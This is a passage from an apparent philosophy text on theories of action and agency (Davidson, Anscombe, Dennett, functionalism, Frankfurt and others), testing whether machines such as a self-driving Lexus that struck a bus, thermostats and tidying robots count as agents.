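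Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In the climber's case, the deviance occurs between his state of mind and the movement of his hands. It can also occur later, as in an example Davidson repeats from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone and misses by a mile, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The man wanted the victim dead and his shot caused the death, but it is at least doubtful that he killed him intentionally.

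The obvious repair is to require that the reason cause the action in the right way, but Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is. Ferrero points out in *Intention*, a chapter on Davidson, that Davidson does not seem to have regarded this as fatal. Davidson never expected the laws of physics to match the standards by which we call an action reasonable, so he had no reason to expect a purely causal account of deviance.

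A proposal that Speaks outlines is more useful for examining a robot. For simple bodily movements, it requires the agent to keep guiding the movement, which the climber does not do as his fingers slip. For more elaborate actions, it requires events to follow the agent's plan, and the stampede was not part of the gunman's plan. Such guidance looks much like the feedback that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described, and a machine that corrects its path as it moves guides its movement more than the climber did. But guidance only helps to show that a belief and a want caused a movement in the right way, so it is useful only if the machine has a belief and a want.

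### Causes and the agent's own knowledge

The climber also shows where Anscombe and Davidson disagree. If we ask him why he let go, he can truthfully say that the thought of it unnerved him. For Anscombe, that answer gives a mental cause, like the face at the window, and the question "Why?" in her special sense does not apply. She need not say which causal routes are the right ones, because on her view a motive is not a cause at all. But she relies on the difference between giving a reason and reporting a cause, which Davidson hoped to explain. She can classify the climber's answer correctly, but the driver who might have been signalling or waving remains a problem for her, at least if he is not sure himself which he was doing.

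Anscombe also requires that agents know what they are doing, but Davidson's requirement is weaker. A man pressing hard on a pad to make ten carbon copies may doubt that the pressure is reaching the last sheet. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally, although he knows only that he is trying to. Davidson still requires the man to know what he is doing under some description.

Commentators disagree about how much this addition matters. Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, reports the standard reading, on which only an event's causal history makes it an action and the agent's awareness at the time is irrelevant. Hunter thinks this reading is wrong and that Davidson required two beliefs. One is general, such as the belief that turning on the light would illuminate the room, and helps cause the action. The other is about the particular action while it is happening, and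 constitutes the agent's awareness of it. On Hunter's reading, Davidson's view is close to Anscombe's. The climber example is a problem for this reading, because Davidson could have dealt with it by saying that the man was not aware of letting go as something he was doing, but he never did. Hunter admits that he has no completely satisfactory explanation for this. It seems safest to say that Davidson and Anscombe both give the agent's knowledge a role, but only Anscombe makes it central.

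Someone applying Davidson's account to a machine will look for states that function as beliefs and pro attitudes, and for how those states produced a movement. Under Anscombe's account, they will instead ask whether the machine knows what it is doing in some way other than by monitoring itself as a bystander might.

### Davidson on language, animals and machines

On Davidson's account, only something that can have beliefs can act. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) he argued that only a creature that can interpret another's speech has beliefs. One consideration is that behaviour alone seems unable to settle which description of a belief is right. We say that a dog knows its master is home, but if the master is Mr Smith, the president of a bank, we cannot tell from what the dog does whether it knows that Mr Smith is home or that the president of the bank is. A person could tell us. Davidson had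 written in 1973 that the finer distinctions among beliefs and desires depend on a structure "as complex as that of language".

This shows at most that a dog's beliefs are coarse. "Rational Animals" (1982) tries to show that a dog has no beliefs at all. A man who believes there is a coin in his pocket, and finds the pocket empty, is surprised. Davidson holds that the man can be surprised only if he notices the contrast between what he believed and what is so. That requires an idea of belief as something that can be mistaken, and Davidson thinks that nobody can have beliefs without that idea. He suggests that we get the idea of objective truth from talking to others about a world we share, but concedes that he does not know how to prove that this is the only way.

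That is a large gap, and the earlier step is also open to question. An animal that looks for food where it left it, finds nothing and looks elsewhere has in some sense corrected an error, and it doesn't obviously need the idea of an error to do so. If Davidson's argument works, the bird on the limed twig had no beliefs, so it had no primary reason and did not act, but Anscombe says that its landing was intentional. The two accounts therefore disagree about the simplest agents, so "the intentionality-based account" does not give a single answer about them.

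Davidson did not object to talk of what animals think when no better explanation of their behaviour is available. He compared it to explaining a heat-seeking missile's movements by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. That explanation may help someone who does not know how the missile works, but it does not show that the missile wants anything.

Davidson also did not think that only living things can act. In "The Material Mind" (1973), he imagines an artificial man called Art, synthesised from a few dollars' worth of water and other common materials and physically indistinguishable from a human being. Art winces when someone pricks him and appears to answer questions. His makers can explain all his movements in physical terms. Davidson says that, leaving aside Art's origin, we would have as much reason to regard him as a voluntary agent as we have with anyone else.

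But the makers cannot work out what Art thinks from their knowledge of his physical workings alone. If he says "That's a whale", they may know exactly which patterns of light led him to say it. To know what he means, they must also know what he would say if he learned that the thing was not a mammal, and that depends on what he means by "mammal". They have to work out his beliefs and meanings together, from the whole pattern of what he says and does, as they would with any human speaker. Davidson also warns against assuming that a circuit which would process information for us is processing information for Art, since a computer may be only an extension of our own faculties.

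Davidson's essay "Turing's Test" (1990) discusses the mathematician Alan Turing's proposal to judge whether a machine thinks by questioning it through typed messages. Davidson objected that the messages alone cannot show that the machine means anything by its words, because the questioner cannot see how the words are connected with the things they are supposed to be about. To find that out, the questioner would have to observe the machine dealing with objects and people. The Lexus, by contrast, dealt with objects on a public road but did not use words to describe them.

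### The Lexus under four descriptions

The collision in Mountain View gives both accounts something definite to work on. Suppose first that a human driver had made the same movement.

| Description | The driver's answer to "Why?" | Primary reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steering left | "To get back to the centre of the lane" | Favours being in the centre; believes that steering left leads there |
| Returning to the centre of the lane | "To get past the sandbags" | Favours getting past them; believes that this is the way past |
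| Passing the sandbags | "To turn into Castro Street" | Favours reaching Castro Street; believes that the sandbags are in the way |
| Hitting the bus | "I didn't know I was" | None |

The first three descriptions form a series like the one in Anscombe's pump example. The action was not intentional under the fourth description, for Anscombe because the driver did not know it applied, and for Davidson because no belief or pro attitude gave the driver a reason to hit the bus. Hitting the bus was still the driver's action, since it was the same event as steering left.

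Davidson's account sets four conditions in the car's case: (1) some state of the car caused it to steer left, (2) that state was a belief and a pro attitude, (3) the state caused the steering in the right way, and (4) the steering led to the collision. Google's account of the accident covers the fourth. It also partly supports the first, since according to Google the software predicted that the bus would yield and the car then moved. The third matters only if the second is met, because a belief and a want can't cause anything if they don't exist. The accident report gives no fact that would establish the second. It describes a prediction, but a prediction in a program is not necessarily a belief, and nothing in the report shows that the car favoured getting past the sandbags in any sense in which the thermostat does not also favour 20 degrees.

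That one missing fact decides all four descriptions, and more detail about the bus would not help.

Anscombe's account is hard to apply to the car from the start, because the question "Why are you steering left?" applies only if the car knew, without observing itself, that it was steering left. The car had sensors, but they could give it only knowledge by observation, like the detective's. Its planned path is a better candidate for knowledge without observation. A self-driving car typically plots a path and steers to keep to it, so when it strays, it corrects its position and not the plan, as with the shopper's list. But a thermostat's setting has the same relation to the temperature of the room, and few people would say that a thermostat knows what it is doing. This similarity to the shopping list is therefore not enough for practical knowledge. It is hard to state what more the car would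 need, and the accident report does not supply it.

Google's statement that the Lexus "signaled its intent" does not show that the car had an intention either. Anscombe distinguishes an expression of intention from an estimate of the future by the kind of justification a speaker would give. A driver who says "the bus is going to slow down" needs evidence about the bus, but if she says "I'm going to turn right", she needs a reason for turning, not evidence that she will turn. The car's software did contain both a data-based forecast about the bus and a route that was not a forecast. But a railway signal also indicates what a train will do next without intending anything, and the car's indicator light shows only that some part of the system had selected a right turn.

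Anscombe's treatment of the bird works because the bird wants the seed. We could describe the Lexus in the same way, saying that it meant to get past the sandbags and did not mean to hit the bus. This is a natural way to talk, and it correctly separates the intended description from the unintended one. But to justify it, we would have to know that the car wanted to get past, which is the same fact we lacked when applying Davidson's account.

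A fuller report, with tests in Google's simulator, might favour one of the first three descriptions, but it would show only which goal to attribute to the car if it has goals of its own. On Davidson's later view, the Lexus has no such goals, because it has no language and so no beliefs. Someone unpersuaded by his argument about surprise and error would have to interpret the car's behaviour as a whole, as Davidson recommends for Art, and there is much less behaviour to interpret than in Art's case.

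The test driver presents no such difficulty. If we ask why the driver left the steering to the car, we can give a reason: he or she expected the bus to yield. Davidson counts intentional omissions as actions, so if the driver chose not to take the wheel, that was an action even though the driver did not move.

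## Functional definitions of an agent, 1967 to 2011

Davidson's account raises the question of whether the Lexus had a belief and a want that made it steer left, and the accident report does not contain the answer. Answering it requires knowing what would make a state inside a machine a belief or a want. From the 1960s, several philosophers argued that the state needs the right causal role, whatever it is made of. This view, called functionalism about the mind, allowed philosophers to define an agent in ways that apply to robots, software and companies as well as to people.

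### Beliefs and wants in any material

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed an early version of the functional approach in 1967. In that paper, reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975), he argued against the theory that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. If the theory were right, the same state would have to be possible in the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses, but impossible in any creature that cannot feel pain. Every other psychological state would also need such a shared physical state. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one psychological state, such as hunger, differs physically between a mammal and an octopus. Hungry animals are alike roughly in how the state arises, how it combines with other states, and what it leads them to do.

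Putnam made this precise with a machine table. For each state of a system and each input, the table gives what the system does and which state it goes into next. An imaginary floor-sweeping robot might have this one:

| State | Battery low | Battery half full | Battery full |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Goes to the charger, changes to S2 | Sweeps, stays in S1 | Sweeps, stays in S1 |
| S2 | Charges, stays in S2 | Charges, stays in S2 | Sweeps, changes to S1 |

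When its battery is half full, the robot sweeps if it is in state S1 and charges if it is in state S2. The table describes S2 only through facts like these, so S2 could be a voltage in a circuit or the position of a lever. Putnam's tables can also give probabilities, so a robot in S1 with a low battery might go to the charger only nine times in ten.

S2 does a little of what hunger does, but calling it hunger would overstate the similarity. Putnam suggested that a creature capable of pain needs at least something like a preference function to rank outcomes and something like an inductive logic to learn from experience. He also admitted that everything has a machine table under some description, so the theory depends on which kind of table a creature has.

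David Lewis reached a similar view in 1972 by a different method. Suppose that *T*(belief, want) is a long sentence containing everything people commonly accept about beliefs and wants, for example that someone who wants a thing, and believes that an action will bring it about, tends to take that action. Lewis replaced the mental words with variables, which gives the claim that there are states *x* and *y* such that *T*(*x*, *y*). A belief is then whatever state fills the place of *x*, and a want is whatever state fills the place of *y*. Lewis was analysing what mental words mean, whereas Putnam offered an empirical hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this difference as a particularly important division among functionalists. It affects whether a robot's states must fit the common-sense account of belief or the account psychologists develop.

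On either version, a robot whose states have the right roles has beliefs and wants, and it can have a primary reason in Davidson's sense. Someone can therefore hold both that agents are things that act intentionally and that intentional action depends on functional organisation. The two approaches to agency conflict only if beliefs and wants require more than a causal role, as Davidson thought, since he held that they require language. Functionalism is harder to combine with Anscombe's account, because she denied that an intention is a state that causes a movement.

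This does not mean that the Lexus had beliefs. A driver who believes that the bus will slow may steer left, reassure a nervous passenger, or decide not to sound the horn, depending on what else she believes and wants. The car's forecast, as far as Google described it, led only to a movement. We also cannot tell from what a machine can do what causal roles its internal states have. A chess program that looks up every reply in an enormous list could make the same moves as one that compares possible continuations, although their internal states would have very different roles.

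### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we can often attribute beliefs to a system without looking inside it. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he compared three strategies, or "stances", that an opponent might use to predict a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, the opponent applies the laws of nature to the circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, the opponent assumes that the computer will run as programmed and works through the program to predict its move. Dennett wrote that the best chess computers of the time had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way.

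The remaining strategy is the intentional stance, in which the opponent treats the computer as a rational agent that wants to win and knows the rules and the position. The opponent works out the best move and expects the computer to make it. A prediction from the design stance assumes that each part will do what it is for, so it fails if the machine breaks down. A prediction from the intentional stance also fails if the machine works perfectly but plays badly. Dennett named the stance after intentionality in the sense of being about something, and capitalized the word to distinguish it from doing something on purpose.

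In 1971 Dennett claimed only that it is useful to treat the computer as if it had beliefs. His definition did not say that it really had them, so he thought doubts on that point were misplaced. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went much further, arguing that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense, and that there is nothing more to having beliefs than being predictable in this way.

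To use the intentional stance, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, and the beliefs it ought to have given its interests and what it has been in a position to learn. We then predict that it will act to satisfy those desires in light of those beliefs. For example, if we attribute to a thermostat the desire to keep the room at 20 degrees and the belief that the room is colder, we predict that it will turn on the furnace. We could also predict that a lectern will stay put by attributing to it the desire to stay at the centre of the civilised world and the belief that it is already there. Dennett excluded the lectern because we already knew that it would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

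The thermostat is harder to exclude, and Dennett did not try. He did admit that saying it has beliefs about warmth credits it with too much, because the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. But we could give it an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. With each addition, its internal states play a larger role, and the device could be used for fewer other jobs without changes. In the end we might say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. Dennett saw no "magic moment" at which real representation begins, so on his view the Lexus would have modest beliefs, richer than the thermostat's but much simpler than the test driver's.

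This also affects the order of inquiry. Dennett thought we first discover that the intentional stance works on something and then try to interpret some of its internal states as representations, rather than finding representations first and then attributing beliefs. A state is a representation because of its role in regulating the behaviour of a system on which the stance works. If he is right, an investigator cannot establish that a robot "pursues a goal on the basis of representations" before taking the intentional stance towards it, so this item does not belong on a neutral list of functions. The investigator can still begin by recording that the robot stops for obstacles and changes its route.

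### Real patterns

If whether a thing has beliefs depends on how well someone can predict it, then it may seem to depend on who is predicting. Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians to whom we are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. The Martians predict everything we do from the movements of particles. Nozick asked whether, from their point of view, we would have no beliefs.

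In *True Believers*, Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something objective. They might watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict exactly how his fingers and vocal cords will move. But indefinitely many other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians do not see what those movements have in common, they have missed a pattern in the world. Dennett held that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it would work is a matter of fact.

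*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a fuller answer, using frames of 900 dots. In each frame ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, but a computer has altered some of the dots at random. Transmitting a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, the sender can state the pattern and list the exceptions. Each exception's position takes ten bits, so the list takes 90, and the whole message is much shorter than 900 bits. If the computer has altered half the dots at random, stating the pattern saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", so a pattern can exist without an observer.

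He then applied this to the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, which is played on a grid of square cells. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. These rules determine everything that happens on the grid. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of trillions of these cells. An observer who recognised it could work out White's best move instead of calculating every cell through a few hundred thousand steps. Since this observer knows exactly how the machine works, the intentional stance is useful even to people who understand a mechanism.

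Dennett supports his view with a remark from Anscombe, who said that an account of practical reasoning describes an order "which is there" whenever people act with intentions. Anscombe brings out this order by asking the agent "Why?", while Dennett finds it in whatever makes behaviour predictable. The chess player in the grid has order in Dennett's sense, although it cannot answer Anscombe's question.

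The reply still leaves the observer some choices. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both usually predict her well and treat their failures as noise. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not. If she does, Jones may call the failure noise, much as Brown did after wrongly predicting her order in a restaurant. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation gives her real beliefs. If so, the evidence could show that a robot is the kind of thing that has goals without settling which goal it had on a particular occasion. Davidson's question about the description under which it acted intentionally might then have no single answer.

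Millhouse (2021) proposed a criterion that treats patterns more firmly as real. It is based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be enough to compute the interpretation. This makes it harder to impose a pattern on a system through an elaborate interpretation.

Neither version excludes the thermostat, but *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition" that does. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensory input, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. They belong together only because in each the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so a physical description covers those cases equally well, and talk of belief and desire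 adds nothing. An investigator can apply this test to a robot by looking inside it, which Dennett had hoped to avoid, to find out whether its various ways of reaching a goal share a mechanism.

### Choosing what to observe

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defined an agent without mentioning beliefs at all. Their definition applies at a level of abstraction, which is the set of features, or "observables", that someone chooses to use in describing a system. At a given level, an agent must have three properties:

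- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

One of the works they cite, Donald Michie's "Trial and Error" (1961), describes a machine made of matchboxes that learns to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position in the game and contains coloured beads, one colour for each possible move. The operator draws a bead at random and makes that move. After a win, the operator adds beads of the colours played, and after a loss, removes some.

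If we observe only the moves in a single game, the machine is interactive but not adaptable, because the probability of each move stays the same until the game ends. If we observe a hundred games, those probabilities change, so the machine is adaptable. But if we also observe the rule for adding and removing beads, the machine is no longer adaptable, because that rule never changes. Autonomy is the hardest property to find, since the boxes do nothing until somebody opens one. A computer version that practised against itself overnight would come closer to being autonomous.

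An ordinary thermostat is interactive but does not change its own rules, so Floridi and Sanders can exclude a device that Dennett includes. The Lexus is a borderline case. Its behaviour around buses changed after the collision, but Google's engineers made the change. The episode shows no sign of adaptability if the system under study is the car alone, but the car and engineers together did adapt. The result of applying Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's scheme to a thermostat and its furnace also depended on where the investigator drew the system's boundary.

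Once someone has chosen a level of abstraction, whether a system meets the criteria is a factual question. But the criteria do not specify which level to use, so a person who wants a particular answer can look for a level that gives it. *Levels of abstraction and morality* criticises the use of all three criteria. By contrast, *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) accepts the method, using the same levels of abstraction to bring out differences between computers and human moral agents.

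Floridi and Sanders also used "moral agent" in an unusual sense that requires no free will, mental states or responsibility. They proposed setting a threshold on the observables and calling an agent morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If we count the Lexus as an agent and choose a minimum distance from other vehicles as the threshold, touching the bus at 2 mph made the Lexus evil by this definition. Floridi and Sanders called their subject "mind-less morality", and "evil" here means much less than it does when people blame a driver.

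### The tidying robot and the company

Christian List and Philip Pettit kept something like beliefs and desires in their definition of an agent, but their requirements were minimal. Pettit's example is a simple robot that looks for objects that are out of position and moves only those back into place. Nyholm later used this robot in his own argument.

Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, sets out the conditions for agency from List and Pettit's 2011 book. An agent has representational states, which register how things are in its environment, and motivational states, which specify how things should be. It can also process these states and act to make its environment match the motivational ones. For example, a robot registers that an object has fallen over, has a motivational state specifying that the object should be upright, and goes and lifts it.

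List and Pettit add three standards of rationality. An agent's attitudes must fit its environment, one another, and its actions. If the robot keeps trying to lift an object that is already upright, its representations do not fit the environment. If it tries to have the same object both upright and flat, its aims conflict. If it registers a fallen object, aims to have it upright, and does nothing although nothing prevents it, its attitudes and actions do not match. Laukyte's example is a thermostat that reads 15 degrees, is set to 25, and brings the room to 10. If it is not broken and is meant to reach its setting, it cannot count as a rational agent.

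A working thermostat satisfies these conditions, so in the simplest cases they require little more than negative feedback. They also have the same difficulty with describing goals, since the robot's goal may be upright objects or a certain image in its camera. List and Pettit add a way to describe what has gone wrong when a more complicated system fails, since the fault may lie in how it represents the world, what it aims at, or how it acts.

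These states need not be in one head, or in a head at all. A company can represent the state of its market in reports and accounts, set its aims by a board vote, and act through its staff. Cases like the following, which are central to List and Pettit's work on groups, show why it is too simple to object that only the people in the company have beliefs and aims, and that "the company believes" is shorthand for what most of them believe. Suppose three directors agree that the company should build a factory if and only if demand is growing and the site is safe.

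| | Is demand growing? | Is the site safe? | Should we build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director's views are consistent, a company that adopted every majority view would hold that demand is growing, that the site is safe, and that it should not build. It would then fail the standard that an agent's attitudes fit one another. The company can avoid this by having the directors vote only on demand and safety, and drawing the conclusion from those votes. It then decides to build, although two of its three directors think it should not. So to be rational, a company needs a procedure that keeps its attitudes consistent, and the result may differ from what most of its members think.

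Putnam stipulated that no creature capable of pain has parts that separately have the required organisation. He did this to stop a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature in pain. A similar rule for agency would exclude every company, because its parts are people, who are themselves agents. List and Pettit's three conditions include no such rule. This seems reasonable, since people routinely say that companies buy land and break contracts without inferring that companies can be in pain.

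Meeting the conditions makes the tidying robot at most a minimal agent, not the equal of a company. Laukyte notes that Pettit contrasted his "bare-bones" robot with the full agency of groups, and that List and Pettit require more, including a capacity for normative judgement, before they hold anything responsible.

### Baker on the first person

In "Why Computers Can't Act" (1981), the American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued that machines are not agents at all. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, gives her argument:

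1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack such a perspective.
4. Therefore machines are not agents.

For the second premise, Baker relied on the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend something is to think, with endorsement, "I shall do A", and that no name or description can replace the "I". Oedipus could demand that the Thebans find the killer of Laius because he did not realise that he was the killer. He would have seen his situation very differently if he had thought "I killed Laius". For the third premise, Baker held that no amount of third-person information compels anyone to shift to the first person, and that no process that merely follows rules can produce this shift.

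Suppose a robot called Unit 7 stores the information that Unit 7 has a low battery. It might do nothing, because it has no information that it is Unit 7. Baker is right that another name or serial number would not help. A functionalist can answer that the robot needs a state with a different role, one that sends it to the charger without its first having to identify which robot has the low battery. S1 is such a state for the floor-sweeping robot, because in S1 a low battery sends it straight to the charger. This is hardly self-consciousness, but Baker needs to show that an intention requires more than this.

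Berkich denies that acting for a reason requires thinking of oneself as "I". On Davidson's account, a man who flips a switch to turn on the light needs a primary reason, which includes a belief. That belief must be about him, but he need not think of himself as "I". Berkich adds that a caveman who had to endorse the thought "I shall climb this tree" before escaping from a sabre-toothed tiger would lose valuable time. He acknowledges that Davidson denied that animals have beliefs, so his reply adopts Davidson's analysis of intention but not Davidson's view of who can have beliefs.

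Baker later changed her position. Her 2013 book describes a dog that wants a bone, takes it to be over there, and digs. The dog reasons from its own point of view without any concept of itself, and Baker counted it as a minimal agent, meaning one that does not reflect. This gives up the second premise of her early argument for the simplest agents, though the argument may still apply to agents that can think of their intentions as their own. By then she had also argued that being made for a purpose is no defect in an artefact.

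The third premise of Baker's argument is also open to doubt. If everything has a machine table under some description, as Putnam held, then self-conscious human beings have one too, so having one cannot rule out a first-person perspective. Baker could reply that a person, unlike a machine, does more than follow a table, but that reply assumes the difference she set out to prove.

### Johnson on designers and users

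Deborah Johnson, who writes on the ethics of computing, made a different objection in 2006. She granted that computer systems have a kind of intentionality but held that it comes from people. Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, explains her view by contrasting a hammer, which contains no specification of the job it is used for, with a search engine, whose designers have built in what it should do with a query. Johnson distinguished the intentionality of the designer, the system and the user, and held that the designer's and the user's together wholly determine the system's. She concluded that computers can be moral entities, because what they do matters morally, but never moral agents.

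Her view therefore conflicts with that of Floridi and Sanders, but not necessarily with Pettit's. In later work with Merel Noorman, she accepted that a system such as an online trading platform can act on someone's behalf, and denied only that it does so as a moral agent. With Keith Miller, she argued that a traffic light and an officer directing traffic perform the same function but are not morally the same. If that is right, we cannot tell from the functions they perform which of them is a moral agent.

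The fact that people designed a machine to do its job does not by itself show what the machine lacks now. Dennett thought that evolution designed human beings to believe and want roughly what they should, and nobody concludes that our wants belong to evolution. Johnson could fairly answer that Google's engineers have intentions and evolution does not. But a teacher has intentions too, and if she sets out to make a pupil love chess and succeeds, the pupil's love of chess is still his own. Davidson's artificial man, Art, raises the same doubt about whether being manufactured makes any difference. To answer these cases, Johnson would have to show what a machine lacks now, whatever its history.

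The claim that designers and users wholly determine what a system does is also doubtful in the case of the Lexus. The bus driver neither designed nor used the car, but the movement of the bus helped produce the forecast. Johnson could say that the design settled how the car would respond to such a movement. But Google's engineers intended the car to anticipate other traffic, and none of them intended it to misjudge this bus. Their intentions explain the software's purpose but not everything it did.

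Johnson argues that machines are not moral agents mainly because only human beings are autonomous in the moral sense, which requires the capacity to choose freely how to act. An engineer who calls a car autonomous means only that it can operate without human control. Tollon objects that, under the moral sense, we would have to settle whether human beings have free will before we could use it to tell them apart from robots. An investigator can check whether an officer directing traffic and a traffic light respond to an ambulance, and whether either can give a reason for holding up the traffic, without first settling that question.

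## Animal and habitual action as a problem for both accounts, 1978 to 2014

Unlike a traffic light, an officer directing traffic can give a reason for holding up a lane of cars. A spider cannot give reasons either, yet it seems to be doing something when it crosses a table. People also do many things without noticing, and so without a reason they could give. Such cases are difficult for the view that every action is intentional under some description. Animals are also difficult for functionalists, because some very simple organisms look more like agents than far more capable machines do.

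### Frankfurt's spider

In 1978 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted a spider that moves its legs as it walks with a spider whose legs are tied to strings and pulled by a boy. If the boy pulls the strings in the right order, the legs may go through the same motions, but the spider is not moving them. Frankfurt held that the same contrast exists between a man who raises his arm and a man whose arm someone else lifts. Whatever explains the contrast must then be something that spiders have too, which rules out speech, deliberation and thoughts about reasons.

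Davidson could deny that the contrasts are the same. A tow truck might drag the Lexus along the same path it would have driven by itself, and the difference between being towed and driving itself is much like the difference the strings make to the spider. Few people would conclude from this alone that the car is an agent.

The spider is a smaller problem for Anscombe. She thought a bird's landing could be intentional although the bird has no words for what it is doing, and she could say the same of the spider's walk. Butterfill, in *Lecture 16*, points out that spiders have intentions on some coherent definitions of intention and lack them on others, so facts about spiders help only once someone has chosen a definition. In laboratory experiments, jumping spiders of the species *Portia labiata* picked out a route to their prey and followed it later, when the prey was out of sight. This is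 good evidence that these spiders have intentions if an intention is a representation that guides what an animal does, but much weaker evidence if an intention requires the animal to treat something as a reason.

### Guidance and the coasting driver

In *The problem of action* (1988), a reprint of his 1978 paper, Frankfurt proposes that a movement is an action when the agent is guiding it while it goes on. He accepts that actions have causes but denies that a particular kind of causal history makes a movement an action.

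His explanation starts with purposive behaviour. Under the definition quoted in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci 2013), behaviour is purposive when it is subject to adjustments that make up for interference, and when whatever explains the need for an adjustment does not also explain the adjustment itself. A stream that flows round a boulder meets the first requirement but not the second, because the slope that drove the water against the boulder also drives it round. If a spider walks round the boulder, something in the spider explains the adjustment.

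Behaviour can be purposive without being action. Frankfurt's example, which Carter cites, is a person's pupils widening as the light fades. A mechanism within the person, rather than the person, guides this movement.

An agent can guide a movement without doing anything. Frankfurt imagines a driver who is coasting downhill, satisfied with the car's speed and direction, and who never touches the controls. The car is still moving under his guidance because he is prepared to intervene and can do so more or less effectively. By this standard, the test driver in Mountain View may have been guiding the Lexus when it hit the bus, since he or she was watching and could have taken the wheel. The software may also have been guiding the car, since it was steering at the time. The idea of guidance does not distinguish an agent's guidance from a mechanism's, so Frankfurt needs some other way to tell them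 apart if he is to separate the raised arm from the widening pupil.

Di Nucci thinks guidance explains why Davidson's climber did not let go of the rope intentionally: he had lost control of his grip. Di Nucci also sees a danger of circularity, because if controlling a movement is something we do, an account of action in terms of control already relies on the notion of action. His solution is to treat guidance as a passive form of control, possibly a disposition. But the coasting driver is ready to brake or steer, and those are actions. If we describe his readiness without using the notion of action, as a tendency to correct the car's course, then a car that keeps itself in lane has it too.

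The guidance account also has a problem with people who could not have intervened. In 1969 Frankfurt described a man who decides by himself to do something while someone else stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Frankfurt concluded that the man can be responsible although he could not have done otherwise. In another paper, Di Nucci argues that this conclusion is incompatible with the guidance account. If acting requires being able to correct one's course, and the other person would block any correction, it is unclear whether the man acts at all. In a simpler case, a driver coasts downhill unaware that his brakes and steering have failed. He is no longer guiding the car, though he thinks and does exactly what Frankfurt's driver does.

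Other philosophers have extended Frankfurt's view to passive, automatic and habitual actions. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) criticizes these extensions and recommends Anscombe's approach. Frankfurt's objection about causal histories applies to Davidson but not to Anscombe, so it does not count against this recommendation.

### Acts that are intentional under no description

Brian O'Shaughnessy held in *The Will* (1980) that idle movements, such as those of the tongue while one is thinking about something else, are acts even though they are not intentional under any description. A person asked why he is moving his tongue will say that he did not know he was, so Anscombe's question does not apply. Yet the movement is not a spasm, and he can usually stop it once he notices. Hyman, in *Three Fallacies about Action*, gives the similar example of someone who pulls a blanket across himself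 in his sleep. Hyman counts this as an action, though not a voluntary one.

Habits are easier for Davidson to explain. Suppose a woman sets out for the shops on a Saturday and takes the turning for her office, as she does every weekday. She did not mean to turn towards the office, but she was driving on purpose when she signalled, slowed for a cyclist and steered round the corner, so what she did was intentional under some description. Idly moving the tongue does not seem to be part of any larger intentional activity. Davidson would have to say that it is not an action, which is a possible but uncomfortable answer, because it puts the tongue's movement in the same class as the pupil's.

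Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, extended agency further, to organisms too simple to represent anything. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface. For Burge, the whole organism swims, and its swimming can go well or badly by biological standards that it need not understand. A paramecium also digests food, but digestion is not something it does in the same sense. If Burge is right, an agent need not have beliefs or wants, and "pursues a goal on the basis of representations" describes only some agents.

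### Hyman's argument and the spilled coffee

Hyman holds that to act is to cause a change of some kind. Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, had argued that acid is an agent when it dissolves a lump of zinc. Unlike the acid, the man who drops the zinc in can choose whether to act, and can choose for a reason, but they regard both as real agents of different kinds.

Hyman's main argument against the intentional criterion is about verbs:

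1. If acting required thought or intention, the verbs we use to report actions would include thought or intention in their meaning.
2. We could then use those verbs of things that cannot think only by giving them a second meaning.
3. But "grind" means the same thing whether a cook grinds meat or a bird's gizzard grinds seeds.
4. So acting does not require thought or intention.

He admits that if we hear that Paul built a shed, we assume Paul knew what he was doing, but we make no such assumption about wasps building a nest. He thinks this difference comes from what we know about people. Similarly, if we hear that the Pope walked across St Peter's Square, we assume he had clothes on, even though wearing clothes is not part of what "walk" means.

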